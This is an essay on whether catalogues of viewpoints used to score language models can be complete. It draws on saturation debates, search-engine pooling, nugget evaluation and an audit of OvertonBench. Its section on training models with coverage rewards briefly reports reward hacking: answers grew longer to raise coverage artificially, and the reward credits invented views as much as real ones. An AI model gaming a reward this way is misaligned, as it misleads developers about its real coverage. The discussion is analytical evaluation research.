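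Suppose someone in the assisted-dying study says, "My father asked the nurses to help him die, and they changed the subject." One analyst might read this as being about losing control over one's own death, and another as being about how professionals avoid talking about dying. Both readings fit the words, and someone with a different theory could later offer a third. The number of themes counted in the 60 replies would therefore depend on which readings the analyst had thought of and decided to keep.

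Braun and Clarke also attribute the small numbers of interviews reported in studies of saturation to codes that are often broad and superficial. In one study of African American men and health care, a single code, "experimentation", covered research studies, "guinea pigs" and teaching hospitals, whether the men described experiences or beliefs. When codes are that broad, a later interview is unlikely to need a new code. Some researchers also turn their interview questions into themes, which makes saturation almost inevitable because every interviewee answers the same questions. The studies also give little explanation for their criteria. Most count a code as found after a single instance, while one study requires three instances of a theme.

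### Where the authors allow saturation

Braun and Clarke distinguish three kinds of thematic analysis and accept that saturation is generally coherent with the first two, when researchers assume there is something to discover. In the first, "coding reliability" analysis, several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure how often they agree. The second, "codebook" analysis, also relies on a structured list of codes. In the third, their own "reflexive" analysis, the codes are never final. Braun and Clarke also list circumstances in which a claim of "nothing new" might be justified, but only some of these apply to the assisted-dying catalogue.

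| Circumstance | Assisted-dying catalogue |
|---|---|
| Interviewers ask fairly structured questions | Yes, everyone gets the same main questions |
| Coders record obvious meaning | Mostly, since holders must recognise their own view |
| The data are relatively concrete | No, many of the reasons are moral |
| Participants are alike and come from one setting | No, they are adults from a whole country |
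| Codes are containers for broad topics | No, each entry has a stance and a reason |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. Structured questions and obvious meanings give "nothing new" a fairly stable sense, and the catalogue has both. Similar participants and broad codes mainly speed up saturation, so a catalogue without them will take longer to finish, but the idea of finishing it still makes sense.

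### One word for several judgements

Claims of saturation are also hard to assess because researchers make them at different stages of their work. An interviewer can notice the repetition of earlier comments, one of the four meanings that Saunders and colleagues identified, before anyone has coded the data. The original meaning, from grounded theory, requires a much more advanced analysis. Saunders and colleagues warn that data that look alike at first may turn out to illustrate different ideas. For example, "I wouldn't want a doctor to do it" could come from someone who supports assisted dying without doctors or from someone who opposes it altogether. An interviewer listening for repetition might conclude that the second speaker had added nothing new.

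Saunders and colleagues also object that a researcher who stops at saturation is predicting what further interviews would have contained, which can only be tested by holding them. Researchers often seem uneasy about this. In one study that Saunders and colleagues quote, a team declared saturation after the tenth interview and then held two more to confirm it. Saunders and colleagues suggest treating saturation as a matter of degree and asking how much is enough.

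Opinion polls have the same logical gap, because they also infer the views of people who were not asked from the answers of people who were. Pollsters deal with it by sampling at random and giving a margin of error. A compiler can do something similar by estimating the missing mass, although the estimate is rough.

Saunders and colleagues' remark about coding is harder to answer. Some researchers offer saturation as a sign that their coding is trustworthy, but saturation is "a direct and automatic consequence" of the coding decisions, so it can't be independent evidence for them. In the assisted-dying study, a coder who files every unusual reply under the nearest existing entry will reach saturation early, and the coding record will appear to confirm it.

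Even so, many journals have come to expect researchers to claim saturation. O'Reilly and Parker (2013), in *‘Unsatisfactory Saturation’*, report that a reviewer criticised one of their papers for not mentioning it. The paper used conversation analysis, the close study of how people talk to each other. This method usually relies on small collections of naturally occurring talk and has its own standards of quality, but the reviewer's request came from the journal's general criteria for qualitative research. Braun and Clarke note that COREQ, a widely used 32-item reporting checklist, includes an item on whether data saturation was discussed. They have also heard from researchers who use their reflexive method and claim saturation only because reviewers and editors insisted.

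O'Reilly and Parker want researchers to stop treating saturation as a test for all qualitative work. They still accept it when researchers begin with a focused idea, because the idea sets limits within which saturation is achievable. They also note that a study's findings may be valid even if it fell short of saturation and so did not fully explore its subject. Likewise, the nine views in the catalogue on assisted dying are real views even if three others are missing.

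### How researchers use the claim in practice

Vasileiou, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, examined 214 studies that three health journals published between 2003 and 2017. Only 60 (28%) gave any reason for the number of interviews. Those 60 gave 83 reasons in total, of which 46 concerned saturation. The next most common reason, practical limits such as time and money, appeared eight times.

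A few of the 46 studies mentioned saturation only to reject it or to report that they hadn't reached it. Vasileiou and colleagues found that the other studies' claims of saturation were "never substantiated" by reference to the study's own procedures. Some cited other people's work instead. One study considered 13 participants sufficient on the grounds that earlier publications, including work by Clarke and Braun, had recommended at least 12. Braun and Clarke complain that a paper credited them with this minimum, although they say nothing like it in the work it cited.

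Whether a study justifies its sample size seems to depend more on the journal's custom than on the size of the study. About half of the articles in the medical and psychology journals gave a justification, compared with 17% in the sociology journal, and studies with more interviews were no more likely to give one. Some researchers did not seem to trust their own claims of saturation. One team listed its small sample of 11 people as a limitation, but added that it was large enough for no new themes to emerge.

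Vasileiou and colleagues could assess only what the articles reported, so some teams may have tracked their codes carefully and left the details out. Their review also covered only three health journals. But Rahimi and Khatooni (2024), in *Saturation in qualitative research: An evolutionary concept analysis*, cite a separate review of 220 qualitative studies that similarly found that 80% used saturation to justify their sample and explained it superficially. Writing only that "saturation was reached" is therefore common practice, but it gives readers no reason to infer that the catalogue is complete.

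Despite the criticism, the recent methods article *Qualitative data analysis* still describes data saturation as a major aim of qualitative research.

### Information power

*Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies* (Malterud, Siersma and Guassora, 2016) proposes the best-known alternative to saturation, which is to judge a sample by its "information power". The more relevant information the participants provide, the fewer of them a study needs. Five considerations affect how many are needed, and Sim and colleagues explain the direction of each effect.

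| Consideration | Fewer people are enough if | Assisted-dying catalogue | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of the study | The aim is narrow | The aim is to find every qualifying view | Larger |
| Specificity of the sample | Participants closely match the aim | Any adult can take part | Larger |
| Use of theory | An established theory guides the study | No theory predicts people's reasons | Larger |
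| Quality of dialogue | Interviews are rich | Interviewers ask follow-up questions | Smaller |
| Analysis strategy | The study examines a few cases in depth | The study compares many people | Larger |

Four of the five considerations call for a larger sample, which is a useful warning to anyone planning to stop at 12 interviews, but they don't show whether the sample should be 80 people or 800.

The ratings can also be hard to make. *Municipal officials' subjective distress in coordinating with the national government*, a study of the clean-up after the Fukushima nuclear accident, describes its aims as both narrow and broad. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Perceived Effectiveness of Video-Based Patient Records* notes that researchers can judge the quality of dialogue only once they are collecting data. Sim and colleagues say that the considerations may affect one another, so a researcher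 can't simply add them up. They also suspect that information power, like the statistical formulas for sample size, treats information as something to extract from people. Braun and Clarke nevertheless find the concept useful for reflexive work, partly because its name is "seductively concrete enough for the positivist-inclined gatekeeper", meaning a reviewer who expects qualitative research to look like measurement.

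For a catalogue, the main problem is with the quality of dialogue. An excellent two-hour interview with a hospice nurse may explain one view in depth, including exceptions that a short survey reply would omit. But if each person holds one view, the interview can add at most one entry, besides any views the nurse reports from other people. Rich dialogue therefore reduces the number of people needed to write an entry much more than the number needed to find all the entries.

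*Determinants of readiness to implement forensic patient-oriented research* describes information power as suitable for studies that don't need an exhaustive description, and a catalogue comes close to needing one. The researchers in the invented study could still use the five considerations to plan their conversations with people who hold a particular view, because those conversations have a narrow aim and everyone in them has directly relevant experience. To judge how many views are missing, the researchers would have to go back to random sampling and the estimates based on it.

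### A claim that holds under stated conditions

Someone who scores language models has to keep the list fixed, even if a reflexive analyst might treat the same interviews differently. Otherwise, a model tested in March and another tested in June would be scored against different lists, and the difference in their scores might come entirely from the revisions. Fixing the list makes scores comparable, but it doesn't show that this was the only reasonable list.

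The compiler should therefore make a conditional claim. For the invented study, it might read, "This catalogue is complete for adults in this country, in the year of the interviews, with a separate entry for each stance and main reason." The compiler would also state the rule for admitting views, which here is that someone holds the view for a stated reason. Under these conditions the catalogue has nine of the twelve qualifying perspectives, so the claim is false. More importantly, someone could show this by finding one adult in the country whose position matches none of the nine entries.

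A new interpretation of the old interviews may explain something about the catalogue's entries, but it does not add one. Suppose a theorist rereads the 60 replies and argues that views 1, 4 and 7 all express distrust of institutions. That could be a good theme as Braun and Clarke define it, a pattern of shared meaning around a central concept. But no respondent has offered "I distrust institutions" as a position on assisted dying, and supporters of view 1 would not accept it as a substitute for their own.

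Braun and Clarke's objection is weaker against a list of perspectives than against a list of themes, because a perspective, unlike a theme, has holders who can reject the compiler's description of it. The objection still has some force, because some people work out their main reason only when an interviewer asks for it, and they might give a different one a week later. In those cases the interview helped to create the view that the compiler is counting.

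### What the conditions leave out

A critic can reply that the neutral phrase "main reason" in the conditions hides the compiler's choices. Suppose one respondent says, "Mum was in agony at the end, and it was her life." One coder could file this under view 1, because a person's life is their own, and another under view 2, because medicine cannot relieve all suffering. Both would be following the published conditions, which require coders to use the main reason but don't identify which reason that is. With 60 replies, the compiler may make dozens of such decisions that readers never see.

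The conditions also leave out the interviewer. Two interviewers could ask the same person the same main question, follow up on different parts of the answer, and record different views. A compiler who sets the conditions after reading the replies can also choose ones that the list already satisfies, just as a 5% floor raised completeness from 0.75 to 1.0 without any new interviews.

Compilers can prevent that last problem by publishing the conditions before they start. They can expose some of the other choices by having two teams each build the catalogue from the same conditions, with neither seeing the other's codes or entries until both lists are final. Braun and Clarke argue that when a second coder is given a finished codebook, agreement shows, at best, that the coders had the same training, often with coarse codes designed to make agreement easy to measure. The two teams should therefore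 train separately and write their own codebooks.

Suppose a second team sorts the same 60 replies and also finds nine views. The totals match but the lists differ, which nobody would notice if the teams published only their totals. Six entries are the same. The second team has combined views 2 and 3 into one entry about suffering that medicine can't relieve, and has split view 7 into pressure from relatives and a sense of being a burden.

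The test for splitting an entry, which asks holders whether they accept each other's statements, can help settle both differences. Someone who would allow assisted dying only for the terminally ill will reject an entry that also includes people with years to live, so views 2 and 3 should stay separate. If the answers about view 7 are mixed, the compiler can keep both versions of the list and check whether the choice changes any model's score.

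Using the same replies tests the coding but not the interviews. In a fuller test, each team would interview its own 60 people, finish its list, and then code the other team's transcripts. Suppose only the first team's list includes the view that assisted dying should be legal without doctors. If the second team finds that view in the first team's transcripts, the lists probably differed because the teams met different people or asked different follow-up questions. If it doesn't, the teams are interpreting the same words differently, and interviewing more people won't resolve that.

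Neither Braun and Clarke nor Saunders and colleagues test a procedure like this, so how often two teams would agree is an open question. Agreement would also be weak evidence of completeness if the teams were too similar. Two teams from the same medical school might both overlook a view common among people who avoid doctors. It would be better to pair one of them with a team from a disability organisation, even though their lists would probably match less closely.

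The critic would still have a point, because both teams accepted the same question, population and level of detail. Their agreement can show that other people following the same rules arrive at much the same list, but not that the rules were good. To test the rules, the second team would have to choose its own, and its entries might then be too different to match with the first team's one by one. The compiler could still score the same models' answers against both catalogues and check whether the models rank the same.

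## What missing perspectives do to a coverage score

Two teams may list the same nine views about assisted dying and both miss three others. A model's coverage score is then based on nine views, although twelve qualify. The size of the error depends on the share of views that are missing and on how well the model represents those views.

Let *k* be the catalogue's completeness. Let *a* be the share of the listed views that an answer represents, which is the reported coverage score, and let *b* be the share of the missing views that it represents. Listed views make up a share *k* of the full range and missing views make up the rest, so:

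true score = *ka* + (1 − *k*)*b*

Subtracting this from the reported score gives the error:

*a* − *ka* − (1 − *k*)*b* = (1 − *k*)(*a* − *b*)

The error is zero if the catalogue is complete or if *a* equals *b*. Similarly, if an exam covers nine of the twelve topics on a syllabus, a student who knows all twelve equally well gets a fair mark, but one who revised only those nine gets too high a mark.

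Evaluators can estimate *k* roughly from how many people hold each view, but they can't observe *b*, because nobody has written down the missing views. They can often guess that *a* is larger than *b*, since interviews and models both tend to miss rare views. In *Argument Collapse*, the models' recovery rate was about 30 percentage points lower for human arguments that only one person had made. If a model's coverage were lower by the same amount for missing views than for listed ones, a catalogue with a completeness of 0.75 would overstate the model's score by about 0.08.

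Missing perspectives can also make the score too low. Suppose the researchers interview only the campaign to legalise assisted dying and list its four views. A model's answer gives one of those four and all four that favour a ban. It scores 1/4, or 0.25, although it represents 5 of the 12 views, or 0.42. The researchers missed common views here, and a model trained on a wide range of text may cover those better than the researchers do.

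### How a ranking can reverse

Missing views can change how models rank if some models represent those views better than others. Suppose two models, A and B, answer the question about assisted dying, and the evaluators score them against the nine listed views.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed views represented | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Missing views represented | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reported coverage | 0.67 | 0.56 |
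| True coverage | 6/12 = 0.50 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| Reported validity | 6/6 = 1.00 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| True validity | 6/6 = 1.00 | 8/8 = 1.00 |

The evaluators would report that A won, although B represents two more views. A's score is 0.17 too high and B's is 0.11 too low.

B also does worse on validity. Real people hold each of its eight views, but three aren't in the catalogue, so its validity falls to 5/8. A model that gave five listed views and made up three more would get the same score.

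Combining the two measures makes the reversal worse. Evaluators often use the harmonic mean of recall and precision, known as F1, which here would combine coverage and validity. On the nine-entry list, A scores 0.80 and B 0.59, but with all twelve views, A would score 0.67 and B 0.80.

Dropping validity altogether would be a mistake because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, a model could then raise its coverage by listing every position it can generate. It would be better to count B's three unmatched views as unjudged and report its validity as between 0.63 and 1.00. The researchers can then look for people who hold those views. If they find some, they should add the views to the catalogue, check the other models' unmatched views with the same care, and then score every model again.

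### How large a lead is safe

Suppose one model leads another by *g* on the reported score. Write *b*₁ for the leader's coverage of the missing views and *b*₂ for the other model's. The true lead is:

*kg* + (1 − *k*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

In the worst case, the leader represents none of the missing views and the other model represents all of them. The true lead is then *kg* − (1 − *k*), which is above zero only if:

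*g* > (1 − *k*)/*k*

On a single question, a lead is safe only if it is larger than the number of entries the catalogue is missing. With three views missing, A's lead of one entry is not safe, and it would need a lead of at least four.

Rearranging the condition gives the completeness that a catalogue needs for a given lead to be safe.

| Reported lead | Completeness needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% |
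| 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.10 | 91% |
| 0.20 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 67% |

A lead of 0.06 cannot arise on a single question with nine entries, because each entry adds 0.11 to the score, but it can easily arise in an average over many questions. Missing perspectives could reverse that lead unless the catalogues are about 94% complete, and few compilers could show that they are.

The worst case is very pessimistic for an average, because overturning the result might require the trailing model to represent nearly every missing view on nearly every question while the leader represented almost none. If chance determined which missing views each model represented, most of the differences would cancel out over 60 questions, but they would not if one model tended to give unusual views and the other kept to familiar ones.

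Evaluators can use a weaker condition if they have evidence that two models' coverage of missing views differs by at most *d*. The lead then only has to exceed *d*(1 − *k*)/*k*. With *d* at 0.2, a lead of 0.06 requires a catalogue that is 77% complete instead of 94%. To get this evidence, evaluators could save the models' answers and, whenever later interviews turn up a new view, check which answers already represented it.

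### Weighting views by how many people hold them

The error formula also works for a score weighted by prevalence if 1 − *k* is replaced with the missing mass, which is the share of people whose view the catalogue lacks. The three missing views on assisted dying have 1.5% support between them, so the weighted score can be wrong by at most 0.015, compared with up to 0.25 for the unweighted score.

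Suppose A's six views account for 80% of adults and B's five listed views for 75%. Among people whose views are in the catalogue, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.76. Adding the missing views changes the scores to 0.80 and 0.77, so A stays ahead. If the researchers had overlooked a community that made up 20% of adults, only a lead of more than 0.25 would be certain to survive adding the missing views.

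The score is stable because it gives rare views very little weight. B represents two more views than A and still scores lower. An answer could omit the three missing views, as well as the view that assisted dying should be legal without doctors and the view that relatives who help should go unpunished, and lose only 0.065. Someone who holds one of those views might fairly ask why leaving it out barely lowers the score on a test of the *whole range* of opinion.

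Wu and Bodhwani give a similar warning about tests that compare a model's distribution of answers with people's. In their example, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The error looks small because the prediction misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it completely leaves out an answer that one person in ten chose.

An evaluator can report coverage scores with and without weights. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which examines the values behind models' clinical decisions, calculates several versions. Average coverage was 0.85 with weights taken from physicians' responses, and 0.62 when the score also reflected how often the model mentioned each value. Under either weighting, a model gets no credit for a value that isn't on the list.

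### What happened in search-engine evaluation

Researchers who test search engines have worked with incomplete lists for decades. To measure recall, they need to know every document relevant to a query, but a collection may hold a million documents. Organisers of TREC, an annual series of search workshops, therefore use pooling. They take the top results from many systems, have assessors judge those documents, and assume that everything outside the pool is irrelevant. A new system that finds a relevant document outside the pool gets no credit for it, just as model B gets none for its three extra views.

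In *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, Zobel (1998) concluded that TREC's measured recall was too high, because assessors had probably never seen many of the relevant documents, but that comparisons between systems still appeared reliable. A slide from NIST, the US standards agency that organises TREC, suggests this was because the overlooked documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. In the terms used above, *b* was lower than *a* but about the same for every system, so the systems were ranked mostly correctly even though their scores were wrong.

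According to the slide, pooling also did not harm systems that had contributed nothing to the pool. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, by Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, describes pooling as inherently biased against such systems. Both claims can hold if the bias is usually small but occasionally large, which is roughly what the figures show.

Zobel measured the bias by rescoring each system without the relevant documents that only it had contributed, as if it had not helped build the pool. According to Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, scores changed by an average of 0.5% in one TREC collection and 2.2% in another. A stricter version of the test, which removes everything that only one research group contributed, gave changes of about 1% for two later collections but 6.3% and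 8.0% for two that involved searching across languages.

Buckley and colleagues then found a much larger effect. One system had built its queries from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. Of the 2,750 documents it contributed to the pool, 405 were relevant documents that no other system had contributed. Without those, its score would have dropped by about a quarter, from 0.266 to 0.202. Even with them, its score was only slightly above the median, so its performance was ordinary although its search method was unusual. Most systems gave the highest ranks to documents containing the words of the topic's title, and in a large collection such documents can fill the pool and leave no room for other relevant ones.

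If the models under test all resemble each other, views missing from the catalogue will probably barely change their ranking. A model that reasons differently from the rest could score much lower than it should, and that may be the model a developer most wants to know about. Buckley and colleagues also warn that Zobel's test can't detect bias when all the systems in the pool are very similar, because each contributes little that the others don't.

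Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, looked for a measure that holds up better when judgments are missing. Their measure, bpref, ignores unjudged documents. For each relevant document, it counts how many documents ranked above it had been judged *irrelevant* by assessors. They tested bpref by randomly deleting more and more of the judgments from three TREC collections and comparing each new ranking of the systems with the original one. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, they treated anything above 0.9 as equivalent. The ranking by bpref stayed above 0.9 until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection and three-quarters were gone in another. The standard measures generally held up less well.

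Evaluators can apply the same idea to validity if the compiler has published a list of rejected views. They would mark each view in an answer as accepted, rejected or unjudged, and calculate validity as the share of judged views that were accepted. Model B has five accepted views and no rejected ones, so its validity would be 5/5. If one of its three unmatched views had been on the rejected list, its validity would be 5/6.

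Coverage has no such remedy, because its denominator includes the missing views and nobody knows how many there are. Buckley and Voorhees also made their deletions at random, whereas a catalogue tends to lose its rarest views first. They caution that bpref might still give an unfair score to a good system whose method is sufficiently novel.

Evaluators can at least count what they haven't judged. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) measures how many unjudged documents a new system returns and how many of them turn out to be relevant. A table of coverage scores could likewise include the number of unmatched views in each model's answers. If model B had three and model A had none, readers would know that the ranking might change.

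### Lists of required facts

The nearest equivalent to a catalogue today is a list of "nuggets", the facts that a good answer should contain. The method dates from TREC's 2003 question-answering tests. An assessor reads the relevant documents, writes the list, labels each fact "vital" or "okay", and checks which facts each answer includes. The score is the share of facts found, as in a coverage score.

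In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), Pradeep, Campos and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could do this work, using 45 sets of answers that research groups had submitted to TREC in 2024. They compared the systems' ranking under a fully automatic process with their ranking under human marking, on the scale where 1 means identical order.

| Who wrote the list that people marked from | Questions | Agreement on the overall ranking |
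|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o drafted it and assessors edited it | 36 | 0.887 |
| Assessors wrote it themselves | 20 | 0.727 |

Agreement for the edited lists fell to 0.826 when Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 questions, so the number of questions explains part of the difference. They also suggest that assessors who started from a draft may have stayed close to it.

Agreement was much lower on individual questions, averaging between 0.36 and 0.54 depending on the condition. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that their method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. A catalogue's errors might likewise cancel out over a whole benchmark but still make the result for a single question such as assisted dying useless.

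The list seems to matter more than the marking. For the edited lists, average agreement per question was 0.490 when GPT-4o both wrote the list and marked the answers, and 0.662 when it marked answers against the assessors' own list. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which generates such lists automatically, describes an earlier system as only partly automated because it relied on lists that people had made. That system's scores agreed well with people's, but this is evidence only that a model can mark answers against lists that people have made.

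Capping the length of a list can remove facts already found. Pradeep and colleagues had GPT-4o produce up to 30 facts and kept the 20 it ranked most important. This usually cut a few "okay" facts and sometimes a vital one. *RAVine* (2025) objects that many questions have more facts than such a limit allows, and shortens only exceptionally long lists. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also uses GPT-4o to decide which facts are vital. A compiler who did this with perspectives would be using a model to decide whose view an answer can safely omit.

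Other refinements apply only to facts already on the list. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), for example, gives partial credit to an answer that offers a correct but vague range when a precise figure is required. Such credit would help with a view that an answer states badly, but not with one missing from the catalogue.

These results only partly apply to perspectives. Assessors can find the facts about a historical event in a fixed set of documents, and someone who disputes their list can check those documents. But the views missing from a catalogue on assisted dying may not be in any document.

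### When the list and the answer omit the same views

The error is largest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, meaning the answer includes everything on the list and nothing else that qualifies. This could easily happen when a language model writes the list and a similar model writes the answer.

Missing perspectives can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a model-written catalogue has seven of the twelve views on assisted dying. A similar model that gives the same seven scores 1.0, although its true coverage is 0.58. A model trained differently gives five of those seven and all five missing views. Its true coverage is 10/12, or 0.83, but it scores 0.71 and ranks lower. Checking the catalogue against a second list from a model of the same family might not reveal the problem, because the second list might contain the same seven views and wrongly suggest that nothing was missing.

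There is some evidence that models leave out the same things. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, cite research finding that models' outputs increasingly resemble one another, including a study of 27 models whose answers contained a significantly narrower set of claims than basic web searches. For their own study, they asked models from eight open families for solutions to climate change, 50 times for each of 64 wordings of the question, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. They then compared each "base" model with the version its developer had trained further to follow instructions and behave well.

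Peter and colleagues therefore use a model as their reference, and they acknowledge the limits of doing so. A base model is a compressed version of its training text, which is a filtered version of what people know, so any narrowing they measure probably understates the narrowing relative to human opinion. A catalogue written by a model has the same problem, because views the model has already lost won't be in the catalogue, and no one's coverage score will fall for omitting them. Peter and colleagues also found that a model specialised in climate questions could help preserve a wider range of solutions, so a compiler who uses models to find leads should include some specialised ones.

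A list written by people is safer but doesn't remove the problem. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that lists of facts written by models can overlap substantially with those written by people, and that scores can become nearly perfect when a system has access to the list or can predict it.

*Rubricon* (2026), a method for writing and improving marking schemes, includes a way to look for gaps. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the scheme, and then a model names specific things that a careful expert would have included but the answer leaves out. For assisted dying, the first step would produce an answer that represents all nine listed views. A similar model doing the second step might overlook the same three views as before. The researchers could instead show the answer to people in communities they haven't yet interviewed and ask each person whether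 it includes their view.

### Training a model on the list

Developers can also use a coverage score as a reward to train a model to represent more of the listed views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

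Each answer's reward has three parts:

- Up to 1.5 for coverage of the listed perspectives.
- Up to 0.3 for uniqueness, which is the share of the answer's own perspectives that are distinct from each other.
- Up to 0.2 for following the required format.

A program matches perspectives in the answer to those on the list by comparing the meanings of sentences. It pairs two perspectives only if each is the other's closest match, and then removes both, so that one vague sentence can't count as several views. On questions with five listed perspectives, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 54.6 when trained with this pairing rule and 39.4 when trained without it.

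The uniqueness reward prevents a different kind of cheating. Without it, answers kept getting longer after the 20th training step, which the paper describes as inflating length to raise coverage artificially. With it, the length levelled off. But giving uniqueness the same weight as coverage lowered the coverage result from 54.6 to 43.7.

The paper calls its lists human reference perspectives, but a model wrote most of them and people reviewed them. They come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with machine-generated values, rights and duties. Of the initial 31,028 lists, 16,123 contained at least one redundant perspective. The researchers removed the duplicates and discarded the shortest lists. They then used Qwen3-14B to add perspectives to 3,284 lists so that each had at least five, and people checked the additions. Qwen3-14B also wrote the sample answers for the first stage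 of training. A view that these models tend to leave out could therefore be missing from both the lists and the samples.

The results depend on which list the test uses. The paper's own test measures how far an answer implies each listed perspective. The outside test is OvertonBench with the adjusted judging prompt.

| Model | Score on the paper's own lists | Score on the adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
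| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved Qwen3-8B on both tests, so the model learned something that carries over to other people's questions. But it beat the much larger GPT-5.4 only on lists of the kind it had trained on. Omissions shared by the training and test lists may explain part of that advantage. Style may also contribute, because training taught the model to phrase perspectives the way the lists do. On other people's questions, GPT-5.4 leads by only 0.013. If that were a difference in plain coverage scores, missing perspectives could in the worst case reverse it unless the catalogue were about 99% complete.

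Suppose the reward rises in proportion to coverage (the real one rises in steps) and the answers from models A and B both have perfect format and no repetition. Leaving out the points for format, A earns 1.5 × 6/9 + 0.3, or 1.30, and B earns 1.5 × 5/9 + 0.3, or 1.13. Training would make answers like A's more likely, although B's answer represents more of what people think.

B's three unlisted views add nothing to its coverage reward or to its uniqueness reward, which would be at its maximum without them. Three invented views would earn just as much, so the reward does not favor real unlisted views over invented ones. If, after training, B replaces its three unlisted views with three more listed ones, its reported coverage rises from 5/9 to 8/9 (0.56 to 0.89), while its true coverage stays at 8/12.

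Wu and Bodhwani state that no training method can recover options that nobody elicited. Adjusting weights afterwards doesn't help either, because a view absent from the system has no weight to adjust. The reinforcement learning paper acknowledges that its data may lean towards the values of majority groups, and that its trained models may inherit this lean.

A model could still learn a general habit of looking for further views, and the gains on the outside benchmark are some evidence that this happens. A developer could test this more directly by leaving some entries out of the reward. For assisted dying, the reward might leave out the fourth and ninth of the nine views. If the model represents those two more often after training, it has probably learned the general habit. If it represents them less often, training has narrowed its answers while raising its reward. Even this test uses only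 views that the researchers found, and the three they missed may be harder for a model to find too.

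## Auditing and reporting a catalogue, with current benchmarks as examples

Nobody can judge a coverage score without knowing how the compilers made the catalogue behind it. Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting results on pluralism. Researchers should state which aim they are testing, whose views they used, how they sampled those people, how they collected the human judgments and the models' responses, and which metric tests the claim. They also want datasets to record who proposed each viewpoint and who validated it. A catalogue's readers need a little more, because they also have to judge what it leaves out. These eight questions cover the main points:

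1. Population and date: whose views does the catalogue cover, and when did the researchers collect them?
2. Admission rule: what does a view need to get in, and which views did the compilers reject?
3. Grain: what separates one entry from the next?
4. Sources: where did the views come from, and who is unlikely to appear there?
5. Evidence for stopping: why did the researchers stop when they did, and what did the last few replies add?
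6. Estimate of what is missing: how many entries have only one known holder, and what missing mass does that imply?
7. Check with holders: how many people who hold each view have accepted its entry?
8. Version: which version produced the score, and what has changed since the one before?

"Nobody checked" is an acceptable answer to any of them, since readers can allow for a gap they know about.

### OvertonBench

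Poole-Dayan and colleagues presented OvertonBench at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They recruited 1,208 English-speaking Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the U.S. population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the benchmark's 60 questions, 15 are political, such as whether to defund the police, and 45 concern values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three, so about 60 people answered each question, the same number as in the invented study.

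For each question, participants wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well each represented that view, and voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people. The researchers grouped participants by their votes, using a version of the k-means method from Polis that allows more than five groups. Each group counts as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

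The table gives the scores after an adjustment for differences between questions.

| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
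| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues report overall scores of 0.35 to 0.41. When they counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers satisfied its group, the score rose to 0.69.

Which model ranks first depends on both the questions and the version of the benchmark. DeepSeek V3 ranks first overall but last on politics, where o4-mini leads. o4-mini also ranked first in a 2025 workshop version, which had 100 participants and 30 questions and grouped people by which of three preset stances they chose. Poole-Dayan later described this grouping as very coarse. A claim about which model leads the benchmark is therefore ambiguous unless it names the version.

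The audit gives mixed results:

| Audit question | OvertonBench |
|---|---|
| Population and date | U.S. adults on Prolific, 2025 |
| Admission rule | Any group that the software separates, with no test of evidence |
| Grain | Chosen by software for each question, with 3 to 19 groups on the political ones |
| Sources | Participants' short statements, plus starter statements that a model wrote for the 45 non-political questions |
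| Evidence for stopping | A fixed sample size |
| Estimate of what is missing | None, but the published results allow a rough one |
| Check with holders | Holders rate the models' answers themselves |
| Version | Workshop version in 2025, conference version in 2026 |

The benchmark's best feature is that the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. The groups also seem to reflect real differences, because people approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group, compared with 49% of those from other groups.

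The sample is less reassuring, because a random sample of 60 would miss a view held by 1% of people about 55% of the time, according to the detection formula given earlier. Participants on Prolific are also volunteers, so the sample excludes people who never sign up for paid surveys.

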